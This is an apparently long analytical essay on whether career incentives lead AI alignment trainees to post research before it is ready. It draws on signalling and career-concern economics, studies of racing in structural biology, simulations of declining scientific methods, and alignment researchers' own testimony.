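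The most useful result from Brass and colleagues for alignment programmes concerns the time before admission. Over about a decade, the share of new students who had taken at least a year out after college rose from about half to more than three quarters, and nearly all of those who took a gap spent it doing research. More than 70% of programme directors thought a gap probably or definitely predicted whether a student would finish, but in the data it predicted neither finishing nor a later career in research. Brass and colleagues presume that applicants take the time partly because they think it helps them get in. Selectors can reward an experience for years, and applicants can keep seeking it, without anyone checking whether it predicts success.

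### Getting hired is not proof of ability

Whether someone gets a good job is a flawed test of how well their public record predicts good research, because employers read the record when they decide whom to hire. The record can therefore help someone's career whether or not it reflects ability.

*Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record* (Tregellas, Smucny and colleagues, 2018) looked at 363 people with biomedical PhDs from the University of Colorado. The 40 who had become professors had written an average of 2.25 first-author papers during their PhDs, compared with 1.63 for everyone else. Non-first-author papers made no clear difference. This is good evidence that universities reward first-author papers, but it doesn't show whether the professors did better research.

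Counting papers also did little to identify which individuals would become professors. Of the people a model predicted would become professors based on sex and time since graduation, 23% had done so. Adding the number of first-author papers raised this to 26%.

MATS alumni give their résumés much of the credit for their careers. The unsigned analysis includes a table from the late 2025 MATS alumni survey, which asked how MATS had helped them. Better research or technical skills had 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. The author's summary ranks connections and résumés above skills, which the table contradicts. Some respondents must have given more than one answer, because there were more mentions than respondents.

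Skills also ranked above credentials in the survey MATS published in 2024. Asked how the programme had helped them when applying for jobs, 49% of alumni named skills and 38% named "legible career capital", or credentials that employers can easily recognise. Both surveys were voluntary, and few people can tell whether an employer hired them for their skills or their résumé. But if alumni are even roughly right, both helped them get jobs, so a high employment rate can't show that their public records track ability.

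A record can also reflect opportunity. Williams, Granovetter and colleagues (2024), in *Sociodemographic factors and research experience impact MD-PhD*, analysed 15,156 applicants to American MD-PhD programmes and found that acceptance correlated with publications, research experience and family income. Students who don't need to earn money can more easily spend a summer in a laboratory, and some will publish a paper as a result. Co-authors also matter. The autumn 2026 trainee had no experience in machine learning but had published a mathematics paper with a well-known mathematician, and suspected that the co-author's name had helped.

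## Why might a trainee post before the work is ready?

A trainee may post unfinished work to get comments, to warn others about a problem, or because the programme is about to end. Economists have also found several ways that wanting to impress selectors could lead to haste. Their models are about job applicants, managers and factory workers, so they show how this motive could work but not whether alignment trainees have it.

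### Signals and what they cost

In most jobs, an employer learns how productive someone is only some time after hiring them. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, therefore compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket. Employers go by what they can see, including signals, Spence's term for attributes that applicants can choose to acquire, such as education. Everyone wants to look productive, so a signal separates strong applicants from weak ones only if it costs the weak ones more, counting time and mental strain as well as money.

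Suppose a trainee would work up to five weeks to gain a reputation for being strong. A careful write-up, with repeated runs and proper controls, takes a strong trainee two weeks and a weak one eight. Only strong trainees will find it worth writing, so a selector who sees a careful write-up can conclude that its author is strong.

Now suppose a quick post takes a strong trainee half a week and a weak one a full week. The weak trainee still needs twice as long, but one week is far less than five, so both write a post and the selector can't tell them apart. The signal has to take long enough to put weak trainees off. If AI tools cut a weak trainee's careful write-up from eight weeks to four, the write-up would stop working as a signal too.

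Strong trainees have a career reason to be careful if selectors can tell a careful write-up from a quick post. Otherwise, even a strong trainee saves a week and a half by writing the quick post.

Selectors probably differ in how well they can judge a trainee's work. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's signalling model to employers who have some direct but imperfect information about applicants, with some employers better informed than others. In alignment, a researcher from the same subfield might notice a missing control within minutes, while a grantmaker from outside it might notice only that the applicant has posted something.

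In Spence's own example, workers in one group each produce 1 unit and workers in the other produce 2, and the employer pays people what it believes they produce. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive *y* and the more productive *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive skip the education if 2 − *y*\* < 1, and the more productive get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold for any *y*\* between 1 and 2, so any requirement in that range sorts the workers perfectly. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the more productive workers much more and improves the sorting "not one bit", as Spence put it.

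A signal can also become compulsory even though employers learn nothing from it. Suppose half of all trainees are strong, so looking average is worth two and a half weeks more than looking weak. If selectors assume that anyone without a post is weak, every trainee gains by spending up to a week on a quick post. Everyone then posts, and selectors know no more than if nobody had posted. They also have no reason to drop the assumption, because they never meet a strong trainee without a post. Applicants to American MD-PhD programmes now take research years before applying. These years don't predict who will finish, and the practice may have spread in a similar way.

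None of this requires trainees to be calculating. Spence pointed out that people can respond to the rewards of education without thinking of themselves as signalling. A trainee might post because successful people in the field seem to do so, and would truthfully deny having a career motive.

### When the number of places is fixed

In Spence's model, an employer can hire any number of people at the wage they seem to deserve, but a training programme has limited places, so when one applicant gains a place, another loses one.

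Suppose each of MATS's 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 had spent one more week writing a post, and the posts had left the ranking of applicants unchanged. The same 126 people would have received offers, after more than 40 years of combined extra work. But any applicant who skipped the post while the others wrote one might have dropped in the ranking.

A fixed budget has much the same effect. When the Long-Term Future Fund ran short of donations and raised its threshold, an extra post might have won one applicant a grant. But if every applicant had added a post, the fund would still have had the same amount of money to give out.

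In practice, extra posts would probably change the ranking somewhat. They might reveal a good researcher whom selectors would otherwise have missed. They might also favour people who can afford to work unpaid, which would change the ranking without improving it. And the extra week isn't wasted if the post contains a useful finding or its author learns something by writing it. Spence deliberately left such benefits out of the example. The argument applies best to posts that people write only because of the competition and that nobody would miss if they didn't exist.

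### Reputation at the start of a career

Spence assumed that applicants know how able they are. Many trainees don't, because they have done research for only a few weeks. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) studies a worker whose ability nobody knows, including the worker. Each result is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. The worker can look more able by working harder. Employers expect this and allow for it, so on average they are not fooled. But they would mistake any slacking for a lack of ability, so the worker has to keep up the effort anyway.

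The effect is strongest at the beginning. Suppose luck varies as much from one result to the next as ability does from one person to another. After a single result, an employer's best estimate of the worker's ability gives half the weight to that result and half to what the employer expected beforehand. The second result gets a third of the weight when it arrives, and the tenth gets an eleventh. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper and finds that its results are qualitatively unchanged.

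A mentor with thirty papers has little to gain or lose from one more, but a trainee's first post may be most of what a distant selector knows about the trainee. Trainees therefore have reason to work hardest on whatever selectors will see first.

A trainee who wants to build a reputation could put the effort into checking the work, so career incentives don't necessarily lead to rushing. Holmström concluded that career motives can help or harm an employer, depending on how closely what is good for the worker's reputation matches what is good for the firm. In alignment, the effect depends on whether the posts that build a reputation are also the ones other researchers can rely on.

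Being early in a career may also favour quick projects. *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options* (van Binsbergen, Han and colleagues, 2023) models investment managers who choose between investments that pay off sooner or later. In the model, short-term investments especially suit new managers, because they reveal skill sooner and managers who do badly can leave the industry. Many unskilled newcomers choose them, which lowers the value each manager adds.

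If a trainee could go back to a software job, a six-week project may lead to an offer, and if it fails the trainee has lost only six weeks. A project that needs a year gives selectors nothing to look at when the programme ends. This favours short projects, though a trainee can still do one carefully.

### Visible volume and invisible care

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the clearest economic reason to expect less checking. If a factory pays by the piece and can't easily measure quality, its workers may produce more pieces of lower quality. The paper also discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers to a statewide test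 to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

In the main version of the model, a worker divides their attention between several tasks and cares only about the total effort. A higher reward for one task then pulls attention away from the others, even if those tasks have not changed.

A trainee with one week left has to choose between running a new experiment and repeating the old one with four more random seeds. The new experiment would add a plot and perhaps a second post. Repeating the old one would at best leave the existing plot much the same, and at worst remove the finding. If selectors notice the number of posts and never ask about seeds, the new experiment does more for the trainee's career.

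Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for any task that competes with it for attention. If people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the best contract is sometimes a fixed wage. Employers can also restrict the competing activity, or give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A programme that followed this advice would give little weight to the number of posts. It might also hold posts back until someone had reviewed them, or pay someone other than the author to repeat the main experiment.

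The advice is harder to follow in alignment than in a factory, where one employer sets the pay. A trainee's prospects depend on a programme, several grantmakers and many possible employers, who all choose separately. Even if MATS ignored posts entirely, a trainee would still have a reason to write them for grantmakers or employers who took them into account.

Many trainees joined the field to make AI safer, so they also care whether their findings are true and have a reason to run the extra seeds even if nobody checks. Career rewards could still affect the decision when time is short, but the model can't show how much.

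### Looking like a fast learner

Career pressure may affect what a post claims as well as how soon it appears. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) considered a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to seem quick to learn. Able managers have better information, so they have good reason to act on it more boldly. A manager who wants to look able can imitate them by acting more boldly than their own information justifies.

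A trainee might write "models scheme when threatened" after seeing it happen in one model with one prompt. A strong claim suggests that the trainee has understood something, while a list of possible explanations can look like confusion, even when the list summarises the evidence better.

Later on, Prendergast and Stole's manager instead becomes too reluctant to respond to new evidence, because changing course would mean admitting that the earlier decisions rested on poor information. If trainees behave the same way, a hasty post does more damage than its first readers can see, because its author now has a reason to defend it. But where able researchers learn faster than others as a project goes on, a prompt correction can be a sign of ability.

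### The timing of decisions

Whether posting unready work helps a trainee also depends on when selectors decide. The numbers in the following example are invented, although the chance of selection without a post is close to the Long-Term Future Fund's old acceptance rate.

Without a post, a trainee has a 30% chance of a place. With an early post, the chance is 45% if readers don't expose a flaw in it before the decision and 20% if they do. If *d* is the probability that they do, the trainee's overall chance with an early post is 45(1 − *d*) + 20*d*, or 45 − 25*d*, percent. This is above 30% whenever *d* is below 0.6, so a trainee who thought readers were slightly more likely than not to expose a flaw in time would still do better by posting.

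Now suppose the selector waits until the trainee has had time to finish the checks, and a careful post gives a 50% chance.

| Probability of exposure before the decision (*d*) | No post | Early post | Careful post, if the selector waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Waiting is now the better choice for every value of *d*, since an early post never gives more than 45%. This result comes entirely from changing the date of the decision, as the trainee is no more honest or patient than before.

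That result assumes the finding survives its checks. Suppose it does so with probability *s*, and otherwise the trainee has nothing to post and is back at 30%. Waiting then gives 30 + 20*s*. If nobody would expose a flaw in the early post, waiting is better only when *s* is above 0.75, so a trainee with serious doubts about a result would still do better to publish it before checking. If readers were certain to expose any flaw by the later date, waiting would be better whatever *s* is. A later decision therefore works best when somebody is also looking for mistakes.

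Whether posting early helps also depends on how much the trainee could gain or lose. It improves the trainee's chances on average when *d* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*), where *g* is what an unexposed post adds to those chances and *l* is what an exposed one takes away. Here *g* is 15 points and *l* is 10, so the threshold is 0.6. Most applicants for a MATS extension get one, so a post has less room to improve their chances. If it added 5 points when it went well and took away 25 when it went badly, posting early would help only if *d* were below one in six.

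Trainees can also influence *d* by choosing when to post. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) studies someone who wants to look good on a fixed date and holds information that outsiders can check only gradually. Releasing it early suggests that the sender has nothing to hide, but gives outsiders longer to find problems. Senders with good information release it as soon as they have it, while those with bad information tend to release it later, when less time remains for scrutiny, or not at all. The same is true if senders only suspect that their information is bad.

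Suppose a post has a flaw, and readers have a 10% chance of exposing it in each week that it stays hidden. If the trainee posts two weeks before the decision, *d* is 0.19 and the chance of a place is about 40%. At eight weeks, *d* is 0.57 and the chance is about 31%. At nine weeks, *d* is 0.61 and the trainee would do slightly better not to post. In a ten-week programme with a decision at the end, a flawed post would therefore improve the trainee's chance of a place at almost any point, and would improve it most in the final days.

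Gratton and colleagues found support for their model in two settings far from research. Scandals about American presidents seeking re-election clustered near the end of the campaign, and companies that waited longer between announcing a stock-market flotation and the first day of trading had better long-run returns. In the model, faster scrutiny also makes senders with bad information less likely to release it. Quicker and more thorough comments on LessWrong might therefore discourage some weak posts.

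A post can also arouse suspicion by coming too soon after a project begins. *Make it 'til you fake it* (Boleslavsky and Taylor, 2024) models an evaluator who receives projects that may be real or fake. Real projects take an uncertain amount of time to produce, while fakes can be produced instantly, at a cost. The evaluator benefits only from projects that arrive after an initial period of doubt. A hasty post resembles a fake in that it can look finished and arrive much sooner than finished work would, though it isn't fraudulent. A selector who followed both models would distrust a post from week two because so little work could lie behind it, and a post from week ten because nobody had had time to check it, which leaves few weeks in between in a short programme.

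### When the same motive rewards care

All these reasons for haste weaken if selectors read closely and punish errors. Neel Nanda, for example, says he thinks poorly of applicants who exaggerate, so a trainee who wanted to impress him would have a career reason to run a missing control, even if that delayed posting.

Shahanaghi (2024), in *Investment Timing and Reputation*, shows that concern for reputation can lead people either to act earlier or to wait longer. In the model, an agent decides when, if ever, to make an irreversible investment. Able agents receive new evidence in every period, and the others receive none. Observers eventually learn whether the investment was good, and they judge the agent on both the choice and its timing. Acting quickly increases both the reputational gain from being right and the loss from being wrong.

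The balance depends on how likely the project was to succeed. If everyone initially gives it a 20% chance, being right one period sooner gains the agent four times as much reputation as being wrong one period sooner would lose. If they give it an 80% chance, the gain is only a quarter of the loss. (Shahanaghi's printed formula inverts this ratio, but the equation it comes from gives these figures.) A researcher who is first with a surprising result can therefore earn a lot of credit. But for an agent who knows only the starting odds, the gain and loss cancel out exactly on average, so guessing quickly is no better than guessing slowly.

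Shahanaghi then has agents care about profit too. If a bad investment would be very costly, uninformed agents stay out, so investing becomes proof of good information and able agents invest too soon. If the project looks profitable from the start, uninformed agents would tend to invest at once, so an agent who holds back looks more discerning, and able agents wait too long. Similarly, in a field where nearly everyone posts immediately, a trainee who waited might stand out, provided selectors noticed.

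These results depend on observers learning the truth before they judge the agent. Selectors who decide in the last week of a programme can see how quickly a trainee posted but usually can't tell whether the finding was correct, so an early mistake may not hurt the trainee until later, if at all.

People may also be more honest than the models predict. Meloso and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which participants reported to evaluators who were judging their skill. Many reported truthfully even when misreporting would have been better for their reputation. Evaluators struggled to work out the reporters' strategies and reacted too strongly to whether a report turned out to be accurate. This overreaction made misreporting less worthwhile. If selectors find errors in hasty posts and overreact in the same way, posting early would be riskier than the timing example suggests.

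### Predictions that evidence could test

If career pressure causes early posting, posts should cluster shortly before selectors make decisions. Clustering alone would prove little, because programmes end at about the same time and deadlines make people finish. It would be more informative to compare trainees in the same cohort who are applying for American PhDs, which have December deadlines, with those looking for jobs, which come up all year. If the PhD applicants posted more in the weeks before their deadlines, the end of the programme could not explain the difference. Gratton and colleagues' model also predicts that posts from the last few days before a decision will need more corrections later than posts from a month earlier.

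Trainees with secure funding should be in less of a hurry to post, because a post does less for their career prospects. Those on leave from a PhD or a permanent job are an obvious group to study, but they may also have more research experience, which could itself make them slower to publish. Following the same people over time would be a better test. If a trainee posted three weeks into each project before accepting a job and three months in afterwards, that would fit the career explanation well, unless the new employer had stricter publishing rules.

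Prendergast and Stole's model implies that newcomers will make bolder claims than established researchers on equally strong evidence. Newcomers might also overclaim because they haven't yet learned how experiments go wrong. Comparing trainees' private statements with their posts could help separate the two explanations. A trainee who overclaims from inexperience should be about as overconfident with a research manager as in public. A trainee who admits doubts to the research manager but leaves them out of the post is more likely to be concerned with how readers will judge them, though some people leave out caveats just to keep a post short.

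A programme or funder could test whether Holmstrom and Milgrom's model applies to trainees. It would tell a randomly chosen half of its applicants that reviewers will look at how many times they repeated each experiment, and tell the other half nothing. If the first group ran more repeats and submitted fewer results, that would be good evidence that trainees neglect checks because selectors don't reward them. If the two groups behaved alike, a shortage of time, money or skill would be the more likely cause.

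## Has career pressure lowered research quality in other fields?

In structural biology, competition to publish first has made researchers work faster and produce worse results. The evidence from other fields is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite. Few fields have an objective measure of quality, so researchers studying publication pressure often count papers or retractions instead, or ask scientists for their impressions. None of this work covers alignment forums or training programmes.

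### The race to solve proteins

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In the most common method, they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and build a model that fits the data. They upload the model to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive whose software scores the quality of each structure. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses these scores to study 20,434 newly solved structures. Biologists can't manipulate the scores, and the scores don't depend on how interesting the protein is.

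Hill and Stein expected important proteins to attract more teams, and each team to cut its work short for fear that another would publish first. To estimate a protein's importance, they predicted how often other researchers would cite its structure, using only facts scientists would have known in advance, such as which organism it came from. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

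Two teams were racing to publish the same structure for about 10% of the promising proteins and 6% of the others. Teams finished the promising proteins' structures about two and a half months sooner than the others, which usually took 1.8 years, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. These times start when a team collects its X-ray data, so they exclude the months spent growing crystals.

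Differences in difficulty seem to explain little of the gap in quality between promising proteins and others. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, which is a good guide to difficulty, the gap shrank by only a tenth. It was still about 0.5 standard deviations when they compared projects led by the same senior researcher, so careless researchers choosing fashionable proteins don't fully explain it either.

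Hill and Stein's best comparison is with structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to solve a wide range of proteins and release the data. These groups have less reason to race, and they published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other researchers. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but less steeply. Hill and Stein treat the difference between the two declines as the effect of competition. By that measure, competition lowered the quality of promising structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months. This assumes that any hidden difficulty of promising proteins affected both kinds of group equally.

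The structural-genomics groups were also quicker overall, averaging 0.6 years from X-ray data to upload. Other researchers averaged 1.7 years, largely because they usually wrote a paper first. Yet the groups' structures were slightly better on average, though somewhat simpler. Early release doesn't have to come with poor quality, at least when the people releasing the data have little to gain from being first.

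Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined that they had preliminary results for a project. Those told that they were very unlikely to have a rival expected to spend 17 months finishing it, compared with 11 months for those told that a rival was very likely. The group told to expect a rival planned only slightly fewer checks before submission, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six checks that included reviewing the code and proofreading. The drop was 5 to 10% for the two most demanding checks, repeating the key experiments and running additional ones.

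They then extended the survey to nine other fields, from ecology to social psychology, and received 8,237 complete responses in all. Researchers in every field said they would finish sooner if they had a rival, and in most fields they planned fewer checks. The survey did not cover computer science. Only about 8% of the people contacted replied, and their answers about an imaginary race may not match what they would do in a real one.

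About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were too coarse for designing drugs, by one published standard. Later teams solved many of the same proteins again and eventually recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing. But a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment, which together typically cost $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

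Rushing would have done much less harm in a field where researchers can add to each other's work. Hill and Stein give the example of the ornithologist Charles Sibley, who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If Sibley had rushed out a survey of 350 species a year earlier, someone else could have added the rest without repeating any of his work.

### How poor methods could spread without cheating

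The structural biologists seem to have hurried because they expected rivals. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argue that methods can deteriorate even if nobody responds to incentives. If the laboratories that publish most also train the most new scientists, their habits will spread.

They tested this argument with a simulation of 100 honest laboratories. Each laboratory starts with an effort level, *e*, of 75 on a scale from 1 to 100, and a power, *W*, of 0.8. Power is the probability that the laboratory detects a real effect. The simulation then repeats the following steps a million times.

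1. Each laboratory begins a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*, so careful laboratories do fewer studies.
2. It tests a hypothesis that has a 10% chance of being true. If the hypothesis is true, the laboratory finds an effect with probability *W*. If it is false, the laboratory finds one anyway with probability *W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*), which falls as effort rises.
3. It publishes the result if it found an effect and gets nothing if it did not.
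4. One laboratory closes. The program picks ten at random and removes the oldest.
5. A new laboratory opens. The program picks ten at random, and the one with the most credit from publications passes on its methods, sometimes with a small random change.

With power fixed at 0.8, the formulas give the following results for laboratories at three levels of effort.

| Effort | Studies begun per 100 rounds | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are wrong |
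|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory in the table publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful. Over many rounds, its habits displace more careful ones, and most published findings end up false.

Very little of that advantage comes from speed. The least careful laboratory begins only 1.6 times as many studies, and the rest of its lead comes from false positives, which journals in the simulation always accept. If laboratories could publish every result, including null results, the lead would shrink to 1.6 times. Selection would still favour low effort, but much less strongly.

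Smaldino and McElreath then let the simulated laboratories repeat each other's published studies. If a replication failed, the original laboratory lost 100 times what it had gained from the paper. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. In a simpler version of the model, careful laboratories could score higher on average than careless ones once replication was common. But a few careless laboratories escaped exposure by luck and had the highest scores, and in the full simulation only the top scorers pass on their methods.

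A simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but not that it describes real science. For evidence, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and that average had not improved in five decades, despite repeated warnings from statisticians.

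Statistical power is a narrow measure of quality and does not measure haste. Low power persisted, as the argument predicts, but it did not get worse even though competition for academic jobs increased over the period. Small studies are also cheap, so a shortage of money could explain why they persisted.

### What researchers say

Some scientists say that pressure makes them publish too soon. Heuritsch (2018), in *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy*, interviewed nine people at Leiden University's observatory, from master's students to professors, for 80 to 100 minutes each. They cared about finding the truth and described curiosity as their main motivation, but felt that the funding and career system pushed them to publish. Heuritsch concludes that this pressure led to premature papers, work that others struggled to replicate and a preference for safe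 projects.

These astronomers had not lowered their own standards for good research, but they felt that the system measured something else. This fits the economic models, in which people cut back on work that nobody rewards, better than it fits the simulation, in which methods can get worse without anyone noticing. Heuritsch's study covered only nine people at one successful observatory, so it can't show how common premature papers are. It also had no independent measure of whether the papers were premature.

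Computing is closer to alignment, since many alignment researchers publish in machine-learning venues and put papers on arXiv before review. In *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people working on AI or human-computer interaction, including seven PhD students and five professors, about why they post preprints. Their motives included career goals, a wish to be noticed among so many papers, and fear that someone else would publish the same idea first.

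One participant, about to start as an assistant professor, mentioned annual reviews and the tenure track as reasons to get a paper out "somewhere, whether it's arXiv or not". Preprints are dated and public, so researchers can show them to hiring committees and grant reviewers as a record of their productivity.

A PhD student said that people used to be able to spend a year on a good problem and make the work solid, but that they now looked for "low-hanging fruit" and had to do it fast or give it up. This is the study's clearest description of haste, but it comes from one person and is as much about the pace of the whole field as about anyone's career.

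Others didn't describe a calculation. Nine of the 15 called preprinting a norm in their community, and one had picked it up from an adviser without ever discussing it. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, junior researchers pick up habits from senior ones in much the same way. A trainee whose mentor posts papers early might do the same without thinking about jobs.

Zhou and colleagues asked about preprints in general, most of which are complete papers. Many participants now post a paper when they submit it to a conference, whereas they used to wait until it was accepted. Readers now see the paper before referees do, but the authors may have checked it just as thoroughly. The interviews are therefore good evidence that careers affect when computing researchers post, but much weaker evidence that they post unfinished work.

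Researchers may also fear being scooped more than is warranted. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, compared the winners and losers of races in structural biology. The winners got more attention, but the losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. Structural biologists still hurried, presumably because they expected to lose more by being scooped than they did.

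### Are productive scientists less honest?

Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015), in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*, found that the researchers who published most had fewer papers retracted, the opposite of what might be expected if pressure to publish corrupts science. They studied 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011, usually because of misconduct, and 2,226 corrected papers, usually corrected because of honest mistakes. They compared each with papers published next to it in the same journal, which removed differences between fields and between journals' policies.

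Authors with many papers and high citation counts were less likely to have a retraction and more likely to have a correction. Retractions were also no more common in countries where publications formally determine promotion, such as the United States, Germany and Spain. They were more common in countries that pay researchers cash for each paper, but in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Fanelli and colleagues concluded that the evidence largely contradicted the belief that pressure to publish causes misconduct.

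However, a high publication count may be a poor sign of pressure. A professor with 100 papers has already met most of the expectations that worry a junior researcher with two. Researchers with the fewest papers may be under the most pressure, in which case Fanelli and colleagues' result for productive authors would be weak evidence about the effects of pressure. The comparison between countries avoids this problem but is crude, because it treats every researcher in a country as being under the same degree of pressure.

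The result for newcomers is more worrying for a field full of trainees. Authors with a shorter publishing history were more likely to have a paper retracted in both versions. They may have less reputation to lose, may not yet have absorbed the norms of science, or may find it harder to defend themselves against accusations. Fanelli and colleagues tested whether output and citations mattered more for newcomers, and found no sign that pressure was the reason.

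Retractions measure serious misconduct, so a trainee's decision to post a result from a single random seed would not show up in this study. Corrections come closer to measuring haste, because they usually follow ordinary mistakes. Newcomers were as likely as others to issue one. But corrections are voluntary, so newcomers may make no more mistakes than anyone else, or they may make more and correct a smaller share of them.

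### More papers or more co-authors?

Critics also often cite the growing number of papers on young researchers' CVs as evidence that people now split their results into smaller papers or spend less time on each. For example, biologists hired by France's national research centre in 2013 had published 22 papers on average, up from 12.5 for those hired in 2005.

The same thing can happen without anyone writing more. Suppose two researchers each write three papers a year. If each adds the other as a co-author, both can list six papers, although the pair still produces only six in total.

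*More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) tested this explanation with the records of 90,735 researchers at Western institutions who began publishing between 1996 and 2015 and kept publishing for at least ten years. Alternative versions of the analysis used up to about 212,000 researchers. Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors by their position in the author list, so the first author gets 61% of the credit for a three-author paper and 46% for a five-author paper. The table compares the first ten years of publishing for researchers who started in 1996–1999 and in 2011–2014.

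| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Output after sharing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials science | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environmental science | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

Young researchers are named on many more papers than before, but their output has hardly changed when credit for each paper is divided among its authors. The only statistically significant changes were a rise in chemistry and a fall in the life sciences. Leibel repeated the analysis in 16 ways for each field, varying choices such as the database and how to divide credit among middle authors. The fall in the life sciences remained, but the rise in chemistry disappeared.

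This counts against Smaldino and McElreath's simulation as a description of these fields since the late 1990s, because the simulated laboratories publish more and more as their methods get worse. It doesn't rule out a decline in quality. Leibel measured only volume, and researchers could write as many papers as before but check each less carefully. Papers may also take more work than they used to, in which case researchers would be working more to publish the same number.

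The main sample leaves out everyone who stopped publishing within ten years, probably including many of the people who felt the most pressure. A larger sample that required only five years of publishing showed even clearer signs of falling output. Pressure may also have already been high before 1996, and a study of change since then would miss that.

### What carries over to alignment trainees

Leibel's warning about CVs also applies to the programmes' own figures. The rapid growth in MATS's publication total is no evidence that each trainee is rushing, because MATS has also trained more people and trainees often work in teams.

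Hill and Stein's result is the best reason to expect haste, but trainees compete differently. Structural biologists compete to solve a particular protein's structure, while trainees compete mainly for places and jobs, so two trainees with unrelated projects can be rivals. Trainees can also claim an idea with much less work. A structural biologist had to upload a complete model, but a trainee can publish a preliminary post in a day or two and then spend three months on the missing controls. Preliminary posts could therefore reduce some of the pressure to rush, but only if the trainee still had a reason to go back and finish. That is doubtful when the post has already impressed one selector and a new project would impress the next.

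Trainees also have much less time to spare. The structural biologists in the survey thought they could cut six months from a 17-month project and still do nearly all their checks. The same proportional cut would leave about eight weeks of a 12-week programme. A team that has spent several of those weeks looking for an idea would probably have to drop some checks.

Careers also move faster for alignment trainees than for junior academics. A junior academic who publishes a weak paper may face years of further reviews, during which others can find the problem. A trainee may apply for an extension and then a job within a few months of posting a paper, before anyone has tried to repeat the work.

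However, mistakes in alignment research are often cheap to repair. A full set of repeats for the MATS debate experiment would cost about $3,000, compared with $120,000 for a protein structure. If the team releases its code, another researcher may be able to add the missing runs, much as a second ornithologist could have added species to Sibley's survey. A result that depends on a company's unreleased model would be harder to repair. Someone must also be willing to do the repeats, and people who read only the original post may never learn the results.

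Forum readers can object publicly within hours. This is faster than anything in the fields above, but less dependable than the Protein Data Bank, where software checks every structure whether or not anyone is interested in it. A post with no comments may be sound, or nobody may have read it closely. Smaldino and McElreath's results suggest that even heavy penalties for the errors people do find would not be enough to protect research quality if selectors mostly rewarded output.

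The simulation depends on a link between publishing a lot and getting hired. That link seems weaker in alignment, where employers say they trust a colleague's reference more than a publication. Forums also accept negative results, so a careful trainee who finds nothing can still publish. How much this helps depends on whether selectors give a careful null result as much credit as a striking positive one.

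Poor habits could still spread quickly, because programmes such as MATS take in new people several times a year and trainees learn from their mentors and earlier cohorts. Fanelli and colleagues recommend better mentoring of young researchers and more open criticism between colleagues. Before a post goes up, a mentor is better placed than any forum reader to ask how many times the trainee ran the experiment.

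## Do alignment trainees post early for their careers?

Some alignment researchers say that career pressure has shaped their work, but they mostly describe choosing easier projects and writing too many papers. No trainee seems to have said publicly that they posted a result before it was ready to impress a selector. Nobody appears to have published figures on when trainees post.

### What researchers say about the pressure

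The most direct testimony comes from the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth posted on LessWrong in December 2024. He argued that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, whether or not solving them would make AI safe.

One reader, who had given up alignment research, blamed funders and the field's recruiters. The reader wrote that both groups had attracted newcomers by describing a desperate shortage of talent, and two years later wanted "tangible results in a few narrow domains". The reader had burned out that year from trying to "get something done" without thinking about where the work was heading. They wanted funders to fund people instead of projects and to support "slow work", in which many small failures eventually add up to something big. They also thought MATS did not suit everyone entering the field.

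A researcher who had lived on short grants said that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to "paper grind" for longer than they should. They still thought one good paper was well worth having, because it shows the author can do the work and makes later applications easier. Over the previous six months they had stopped chasing papers and become much happier. They would have stopped sooner if short grants had not made visible progress so important. They advised people with stable funding, such as PhD students, to spend more time learning first.

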